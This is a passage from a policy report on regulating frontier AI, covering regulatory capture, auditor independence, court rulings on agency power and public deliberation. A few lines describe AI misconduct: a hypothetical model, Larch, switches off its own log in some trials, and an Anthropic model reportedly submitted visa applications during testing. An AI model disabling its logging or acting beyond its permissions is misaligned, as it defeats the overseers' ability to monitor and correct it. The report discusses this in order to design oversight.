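Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued cases more aggressively. They seem to have been showing future employers how good they were.

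Both motives could affect AI oversight. A tester who discovers how a model hides its actions becomes more attractive to every developer as a hire, whereas a panel member who votes to keep a company's best model switched off may not. That suggests stricter rules for panel members than for testers. A panel member could have to sell all shares in AI companies before taking office and take no pay from them for two years after leaving. Applying the same rule to every junior tester might leave the government with nobody to hire.

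### Access and a shared outlook

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that overseers depend almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The strongest outside evaluations come from a few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. METR doesn't take payment from companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission. A company can reward a lenient evaluator with early access to its next model and exclude a harsh one without disclosing it.

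A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure. The July text of FRONTIER gives this right to IVOs, the government-licensed private assessors that would judge the largest developers. But developers have to grant access "upon request", so an IVO must know what to ask for, and the bill does not generally require developers to volunteer bad news to it.

A regulator can also come to see the world as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a 2013 essay on the financial crisis. He suggested that officials are more open to the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. An AI panel drawn from the same laboratories and conferences as the developers might sincerely assume that someone will build superintelligence, and treat every refusal as a delay to keep short. Adding specialists in aviation or reactor safety would help, because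 they are used to industries that must show something is safe before proceeding, though they would need time to learn about AI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also shape a regulator before it exists, by drafting the law that governs it. On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The harm would have to be on the scale that the July FRONTIER bill calls catastrophic. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

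The draft didn't require evaluators to be licensed and let them certify themselves. According to Hashim, it also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER, including rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

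*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, and that a court would guard against abuse of a substantial power, as it does when officials seek urgent orders over workplace hazards. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so strict that officials could never use the power in a real emergency. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should halt the model first and argue in court later.

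Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised changes. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that congressional offices had requested the text, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result.

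The company had reason to fear arbitrary orders. Earlier in 2026, the government had made it cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch and, by Anthropic's account, had shown it almost none of the evidence. This makes a role for a court defensible, even if the draft's test for the court favored the developer. It doesn't justify self-certified evaluators, who would make assessments easier to pass without protecting Anthropic from a hostile president. If Cimino and Amodei are right that congressional offices asked for the text, that is also worrying, because it would mean legislators asked a company they might regulate for the first draft of the rules.

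### Boeing certifies its own airplane

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, who reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose its own and had them report to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. The FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start of the certification, and 79 of 91 by the end.

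The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version could move it by 0.6 degrees and needed agreement between two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees and made it depend on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. It could also activate repeatedly.

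Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training agreed, not knowing that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. (A jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud.) Boeing had a strong interest in keeping training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if pilots needed simulator training.

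Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had not always told the agency what they knew. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of these employees knew of the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of such employees, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

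On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software, but let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

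The investigators also described FAA managers who overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, so doing all the work in-house might not have produced a better result. In 2019, the agency's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the engineers whom manufacturers choose and prohibited interference with their work.

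An IVO would be more independent of the developer than those engineers were of Boeing, since its staff would work for a separate firm. But Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of it, and developers change AI models far more often. Suppose an IVO approves the use of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and the developer then retrains Larch to work for longer without human review. The IVO would have to report that its approval no longer held, but it might not check the model again for months unless someone told it about the retraining. A statute could require the developer to report such a change before using the new version.

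### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

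About half of the plants, chosen by lottery, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent technical colleges visited some plants unannounced soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement, rather than a few dishonest auditors,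 caused the false reports.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board once it knew how much they polluted. The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Gujarat began requiring random assignment in 2015.

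A simple calculation shows why the design works. An auditor that files an honest but unwelcome report may lose the client. Call the added chance of this *q* and the value of the client's future business *V*. An auditor that files a false report may be caught, with probability *d*, and lose its license and all its business, worth *L*. Honesty pays if

*dL* > *qV*.

Suppose an IVO expects $100 million in future business from Larch's developer, has a license worth $300 million, and thinks that failing Larch would raise the chance of losing the developer by 40 percentage points. Failing Larch would then cost the IVO an expected $40 million, so honesty pays only if the chance of getting caught for a false pass is above 13 percent. If the developer is the IVO's only client, the license is worth just $100 million and the chance of getting caught must be above 40 percent. Random assignment brings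 *q*, the added chance of losing the developer, close to zero, so even a small chance of detection is enough. Back-checks raise *d*, the chance of getting caught.

### For and against private assessors

Hadfield argues for IVOs mainly because the tests needed to call a powerful model safe don't exist yet. Researchers must invent them quickly and rebuild them as models improve, and she thinks a market for verification would draw money and talent into that work. King adds that licensed firms could recruit engineers from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes, and that Congress wouldn't have to write today's technical standards into law. Fathom, which has promoted the IVO model with Hadfield, wants verifiers to compete. The FAA's estimate of 10,000 extra staff supports their case, since CAISI could not check every developer on $10 million a year. Independent firms might also report problems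 that the government would prefer not to know about.

The weak point is that IVOs compete for developers' business. King writes that no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Incompetent assessors should lose business, but an assessor may be slow and expensive because it is thorough. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licensing under FRONTIER sets a minimum standard, but developers could still choose the most lenient IVO that meets it.

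Financial auditing has had the same problem. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After both firms collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) considers FRONTIER a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

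Hadfield also defended IVOs on the understanding that CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, would decide what risk was acceptable, as planned in the Great American AI Act. The July FRONTIER text replaced that plan with a test that weighs benefits against catastrophe, which leaves much more to the assessor's judgment. A biased IVO can do far more damage if it judges how much a benefit such as a medical cure is worth than if it only counts how often a model disobeyed instructions.

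### FRONTIER's rules beside Gujarat's

The July bill has separate rules for IVOs and for compliance auditors, who only check that a company followed its own safety framework.

| Gujarat's reform | Compliance auditors | IVOs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company chooses | The company chooses among licensed firms |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The company pays, but can't tie the fee to the result | The bill itself has no rule on fees |
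| Repeat measurements by someone else | None required | The Under Secretary may order a repeat assessment, but not necessarily by another IVO |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None | None, but an IVO can lose its license over a bad assessment |

The bill has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs, even though the auditors are less important. It forbids a company and its compliance auditor to hold a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. Those regulations must require IVOs to report where their money comes from, and an applicant must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a license. The bill doesn't define independence, and a firm that will earn most of its income from two or three developers could struggle to demonstrate it honestly.

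The rules on losing a license are better. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to fall short of the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems. But it works only if someone discovers the shortfall, which for the worst risks might not happen before a disaster. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

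The Under Secretary could probably require fixed fees and routine back-checks by regulation. Random assignment would be harder because the bill requires each developer to "retain" an IVO, so Congress should write random assignment into the bill. SAFE, the draft bill that would put government evaluators inside the companies, would avoid the payment problem but expose the evaluators to pressure from the politicians above them.

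Gujarat's design wouldn't transfer perfectly. The state had many auditors and a standard instrument for measuring smoke, while only a handful of organizations can test frontier models, and giving each extra team access to a model's internals increases the risk of a leak. Two honest IVOs could also disagree about Larch's risk, so disagreement wouldn't prove that one of them had cheated.

Back-checks would work best on narrow results that another team can reproduce, but even then the second team could miss rare behavior. Larch switched off its log in six of 2,000 trials. A second team that ran 200 new trials would have a 55 percent chance (0.997²⁰⁰) of seeing no such case, and would need about 1,000 trials to be 95 percent sure of seeing one. Reading a random sample of the first team's original logs would take less work, and would catch an assessor that had left out the six cases, as long as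 the developer couldn't edit the logs.

### Capture by people who want AI stopped

A regulator could also be influenced by people who want to stop AI development whatever the tests show. In 2023 Politico reported that a program financed largely by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. When the Commerce Department was preparing to appoint Christiano in 2024, some government staff reportedly objected that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity. He now sits on OpenAI's board, which invites the suspicion that he favors the industry.

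Companies can also benefit from alarm. The economist Bruce Yandle used "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe alliances in which one group supports a rule on moral grounds and another profits from it, as bootleggers did from bans on Sunday liquor sales. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that hurt startups. That charge fits FRONTIER poorly because its heaviest duties fall on companies the size of Anthropic and spare startups. It would apply much better to a rule requiring every developer to get a license.

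The campaigners have much less money than the industry, and open advocacy isn't capture. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development halted, signed the letter that ARI and other groups sent to the Senate in September, but so did people from Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding standards and independent audits, and a developer that complied with these could proceed.

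A few appointments could still matter more than any amount of campaign money. A panel hostile to AI could keep Larch off under licensing by always asking for one more test, while a panel friendly to the industry could let Larch run under a veto by never finishing a review. In the delegation model, a bias in either direction harms the legislature equally. That assumption is roughly right for ordinary AI models, where needless refusals also lead to deaths and lost money. But for a system that people couldn't switch off, a bias toward approval is more dangerous.

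The same rules can guard against both. The panel could publish, before a company applies, what evidence would be enough for approval, and explain any request for more in writing by a deadline. Members could disclose grants and past advocacy as well as shares, and nobody could serve while paid by a developer or by a group campaigning on the panel's decisions. Strong opinions shouldn't disqualify anyone, because almost everyone who knows the subject has them. Members could instead record forecasts of what the models they review will do over the next six months. Someone whose errors are consistently in one direction probably has a bias, even if a financial disclosure wouldn't reveal it.

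## Who can overrule, dismiss or bypass the experts

Conflict-of-interest rules may keep companies and campaigners from steering an AI panel, but they don't bind the president, the courts or Congress, each of which can undo the panel's work. In 2026 the White House showed it could control the release of AI models without any panel or statute.

### Dismissal by the president

For most of the past century, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting presidents dismiss them only for serious failings. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most of them in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three.

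President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused her of none of these. The Supreme Court had upheld the same law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but now overruled that case. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who exercise that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

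The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it issues rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court. A panel that could refuse to license Larch, the invented AI model from earlier sections, would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so a president who wanted Larch running could dismiss the members who voted no. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices counted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose members the ruling leaves open to dismissal, so Trump's dismissal of one of its members in 2025 was very probably lawful.

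On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors, upholding their protection from dismissal because the United States has a long tradition of independent monetary policy. But Congress can't protect an AI panel by housing it at the Fed, because the Court barred Congress from giving the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026). The Court also left open whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials and judges of special courts, such as the Tax Court.

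Another possible exception covers bodies that only investigate and inform. Members of a panel that tested models and reported to Congress might stay protected from dismissal, but the panel couldn't stop Larch. If it gained that power, its members would lose their protection.

The ruling changes little for FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE, which give the decision to the Commerce Department, because the president could always dismiss the Commerce Secretary. It matters more for a separate commission modeled on the nuclear regulator. Kornbluh reports that Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas has proposed one. If Congress protected such a commission's members from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the commission's powers in place, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president would then control powers that Congress had meant to keep independent of the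 president.

Congress would find it hard to take these powers back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Court's majority, warned that Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of each house to recover it, because the president can veto the attempt. Congress could reduce this danger by specifying in law that the commission's power to approve the most dangerous systems ends if a court removes its members' protection from dismissal.

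### What the courts require of a statute

The U.S. Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which may not delegate it. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law, but the law must contain an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. Only in 1935 has the Supreme Court struck down statutes for failing this test.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), applied the test to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies, and the challengers argued that Congress should have set a maximum. The Court disagreed, six to three. It pointed out that the challengers' rule would allow a law with a cap so high that the agency had almost unlimited power, but would strike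 down one that tightly restricted the agency without giving a number.

Congress therefore doesn't need to put a number such as 1 in 1,000 into an AI statute for courts to uphold it. FRONTIER's instruction to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk would probably pass the test. But the test does require standards clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency followed the law, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

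The same ruling bears on IVOs, the private assessors in FRONTIER and MONITOR. The FCC relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, which the Court allowed because the FCC has the final say. A law that let an IVO shut down Larch on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge. But the FCC's quarterly contribution rate takes effect unless the agency changes it within 14 days of publishing it. Congress might similarly let a finding against Larch take effect unless the regulator rejected it by a deadline, though judges could be stricter about a shutdown than about a fee.

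The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims an extraordinary power to point to clear words in a statute, but the doctrine's limits are uncertain. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Only three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The others relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. A regulator that tried to license superintelligence under an old consumer-protection law could lose on either ground.

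In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If FRONTIER passed, judges would decide for themselves what "imminent catastrophic risk" means. Judges can also use this freedom to read a law narrowly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* observes that the Court cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly, which made them easier to uphold. A court could uphold an AI statute in the same way but leave the regulator with less power than the statute's sponsors intended.

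| What judges would ask | What an AI statute should contain |
|---|---|
| Did Congress set a policy and boundaries? | The purpose, a definition of catastrophe, and the limit on risk or the factors for setting it |
| Did Congress clearly grant so large a power? | Express power to forbid training and internal use as well as release |
| What do the words mean? | Definitions of terms such as "imminent", and a clear statement of which choices Congress leaves to the regulator |
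| Does a public official have the final say? | A right for the regulator to reject or change an IVO's findings |

Definitions that rely on computing power can become outdated. The FCC case is a somewhat useful precedent because the Court accepted a definition of basic service that changes with technology, as long as fixed criteria guide the changes. Congress could similarly let a regulator lower a computing threshold when smaller models reach specified abilities.

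Courts would probably restrain a regulator more often for refusing a license than for granting one. Larch's developer could show that a refusal had cost it money. Someone who feared that Larch might kill everyone would struggle to bring a case, because federal courts usually require an injury more specific than a risk shared by the whole population. Kornbluh wants citizens to be able to sue to enforce AI rules, as some environmental laws allow, but they would still have to show such an injury. State attorneys general might find it easier to sue.

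### What Congress can do afterward

Congress can summon officials to hearings and make them explain a decision, but a hearing doesn't reverse it. Funding gives Congress more power, because most agencies need new money every year and either house can constrain a regulator by refusing to agree to a larger budget. Congress can also set deadlines. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, similar to laboratory biosafety levels.

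Overriding a single decision is harder. Congress used to write "legislative vetoes" into statutes, which let it cancel an agency's action without the president's signature. It passed nearly 300 of these provisions over 50 years before the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now has to pass a new law to override an agency's decision, and if the president vetoes that law, it needs the votes of up to 290 representatives and 67 senators to overturn the veto.

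If the statute instead barred anyone from switching on a certain kind of system until Congress passed a law approving it, a simple majority in either house could keep the system off. This rule would suit the vote proposed earlier for systems that people might be unable to switch off, but it would be far too slow for routine models.

Congress can also make dismissals less useful by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. These rules need careful drafting. On the nine-member panel from the section on voting, three members would approve Larch at a legal limit of 1 percent and six would refuse. If approval takes a majority of the members in office, a president who dismisses four of the six gets approval by three votes to two. If it takes five votes however many seats are empty, the president must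 also appoint two new members who would vote for approval and whom the Senate will confirm.

Counting seats does not stop a president from blocking a safe model, because dismissing any five members would leave the panel unable to approve anything. For systems that could do irreversible harm, blocking a safe one is a better failure than approving a dangerous one.

### How the White House approved models without a law

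In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to such models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes what followed.

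| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch |
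| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes its voluntary framework but doesn't publish it |

The think tank calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, but the order only denied that its own section created a licensing power. It didn't stop officials from using another law ten days later, so the government could disclaim licensing and still decide which models the public may use. A company might argue in court that export law doesn't clearly authorize control over American users, but one that agrees to a "request", as OpenAI did, has no government order to challenge.

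The administration presents its approach as cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration unveiled its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. There is also a practical case for acting informally. Mythos posed a danger before Congress had passed any law on frontier models, and a formal rulemaking can take many months, while OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch. Even the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

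The think tank's main charge is that the administration runs a licensing system without a statute. The administration decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. At the same time, the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, so other developers had good reason to treat a request as an order. The think tank warns that a president could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such abuses under the present system.

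Some secrecy is necessary, because a full report on how Mythos broke into a network could teach others to do the same. But companies need to know the standard a model must meet to comply with it. Suppose the government clears one company's model in 12 days and holds a rival's for 60. If it publishes neither the standard nor its reasons, nobody outside can tell whether it held the second model longer because the model was more dangerous or because its owner was less popular. The government could publish the standard, each decision and a short explanation, and show the dangerous details only to congressional committees and a few outside experts with security clearance.

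### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump created the group now called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is one of the vice chairs.

The group acted before it had a charter. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the group told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

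At that meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted its charter, giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

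On 3 December, it agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to have held a review by an independent board committee by then.

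The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company can meet the December date by signing a contract. The companies' standards are due 12 days before the group's 120-day period ends, so they may be in place before the government has decided what it wants.

In this arrangement, experts advise officials whom the president can dismiss, and those officials decide. That could work if the officials followed the evidence, but no statute requires them to. Gorsuch's warning about concentrated power also applies. He pointed out that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face another agency's new rule. An AI developer that refused a request from the SI Force would have to consider what the Commerce Department, the FTC and the Pentagon might do next.

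### Independence or accountability

The 1935 Court thought that an official who can be dismissed at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". A president might change a vote on Larch without dismissing anyone, because members can see what happened to others. Staff are exposed too. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that removed the usual civil service protections from tens of thousands more federal positions, which could include some held by people who test AI models.

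But protection from dismissal can also keep the wrong people in office. William Humphrey, whose case created the old rule, was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. He was appointed to the commission in 1925, apparently more for party loyalty than for expertise. After winning the presidency in a landslide, Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey, who opposed the New Deal, so that someone more sympathetic could help carry it out. The Court held that the dismissal was unlawful. An AI panel full of former industry employees could create the same problem.

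The *Slaughter* majority argued that voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters can blame or fire someone for a mistake only if they survive it, so this is a weak reason to let a president dismiss a panel that has just refused to approve an unsafe superintelligence, though it is a good reason to let someone replace a panel that keeps blocking ordinary models.

Several remedies avoid a choice between the two extremes, and their effects depend on whether the danger comes from the president or the panel.

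| Remedy | If the president wants an unsafe Larch approved | If the panel favors the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Little help, because the president can end a term early | Members leave eventually |
| Published reasons | Voters can see that the president overrode the evidence | Outside experts can find weak arguments |
| Mandatory duties | A court can order the regulator to act, if someone can sue | The same, where the duty is specific |
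| Default rules | Larch stays off until the panel validly approves it | No help once the panel approves Larch |

Fixed terms now give members little protection from dismissal. They still help with accountability, since the Senate can examine a member's record before a second term. A single long term would remove the temptation to please whoever controls reappointment, but also the Senate's chance to examine that record. Congress could require the president to explain a dismissal in writing, as it does for inspectors general, though the courts might not enforce a waiting period before a dismissal takes effect.

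Mandatory duties are stronger than discretionary powers because they limit what a new appointee can do. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" stop a dangerous model. If the bill said "must" whenever a published assessment put the risk above a fixed limit, a Secretary who did nothing would break the law. After *Loper Bright*, the administration's lawyers couldn't count on judges to accept a convenient reading of that duty. But courts are reluctant to order officials to prosecute a particular company, so the statute should also directly forbid the company to run the model.

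Default rules apply even if every seat on the panel is empty. Kornbluh points to hazardous waste law as a precedent. In 1984, Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for various wastes by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, companies would be banned from burying the untreated waste. The agency often missed other deadlines but largely met these. For AI, the default would have to be strict enough that a president gained nothing by emptying the panel. But Congress would need to limit the default to the most dangerous models, or a dispute over appointments could stop useful work across the industry.

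The *Slaughter* rule binds only the federal government. A state can still give its own AI commissioners protected terms if its constitution allows, and so can other countries. Congress could override a state commission's rules but couldn't dismiss its members.

Congress could combine the seat-counting rule with the legislative vote for a system that people might be unable to switch off. A president who replaced the panel's members would then need the Senate's help to get a finding of safety, and a majority in both houses to act on it.

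## Ways for the public to share in the decision

The public would have an indirect say if legislators voted before anyone activated a system that people might be unable to shut down. There are precedents in Britain in 2015 and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1977, where elected representatives decided whether to allow a disputed technology and left individual cases to specialists.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

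Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo that has a donor's healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children, so the technique raised moral as well as medical questions.

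British law forbade mitochondrial donation, but in 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to lift the ban through regulations if both houses approved them. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then asked a panel of scientists to review the evidence. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but it listed experiments that researchers should finish before treating patients. In 2012 the HFEA also consulted the public through workshops, a representative survey and an open questionnaire. People who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile to the treatment than those in the representative survey.

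On 3 February 2015, the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, with members free to vote as they liked. Three weeks later, the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against a proposal for further study and then approved the regulations. The Church of England and the Catholic Church both said the vote had come too early.

The HFEA still waited for a fourth scientific review before letting anyone start. It accepted cautious use in December 2016 and licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in March 2017. It decides each patient's case separately and can approve treatment only if it finds a significant risk of serious disease. In July 2025, the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies. None of the babies had signs of mitochondrial disease, although some carried low levels of their mother's faulty DNA.

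The US Congress made the opposite decision in December 2015, when it used a clause in a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering such treatments. Elected representatives made this decision too, but without comparable reviews or public consultation.

### The Cambridge board

In February 1975, about 140 professionals, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. A year later, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that the new federal guidelines treated as moderately risky. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, objected that nobody had asked the people who lived nearby.

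In July 1976, the city council asked for a three-month pause, which it later extended. The city manager appointed a board of residents who didn't work on recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business and served as chair. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and held a mock trial in which scientists on each side questioned those on the other.

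In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required, including a city committee to oversee it. The board wrote in its report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council made the recommendations law on 7 February and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

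The process took seven months, and it could take that long because the disputed work had stopped. If AI development continued at the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would nearly quadruple in seven months (2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8). A public that deliberated that long would be discussing models that companies had already replaced. Fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, so the delay gave Cambridge less protection than people had thought. It also did little lasting harm, and biotechnology companies later clustered in the city.

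### Splitting the decision into two stages

In both places, specialists first reported what they knew and where they disagreed. Elected representatives then decided whether to allow the activity and on what conditions, and a regulator or committee applied those conditions. The table applies this design to the four questions about superintelligence.

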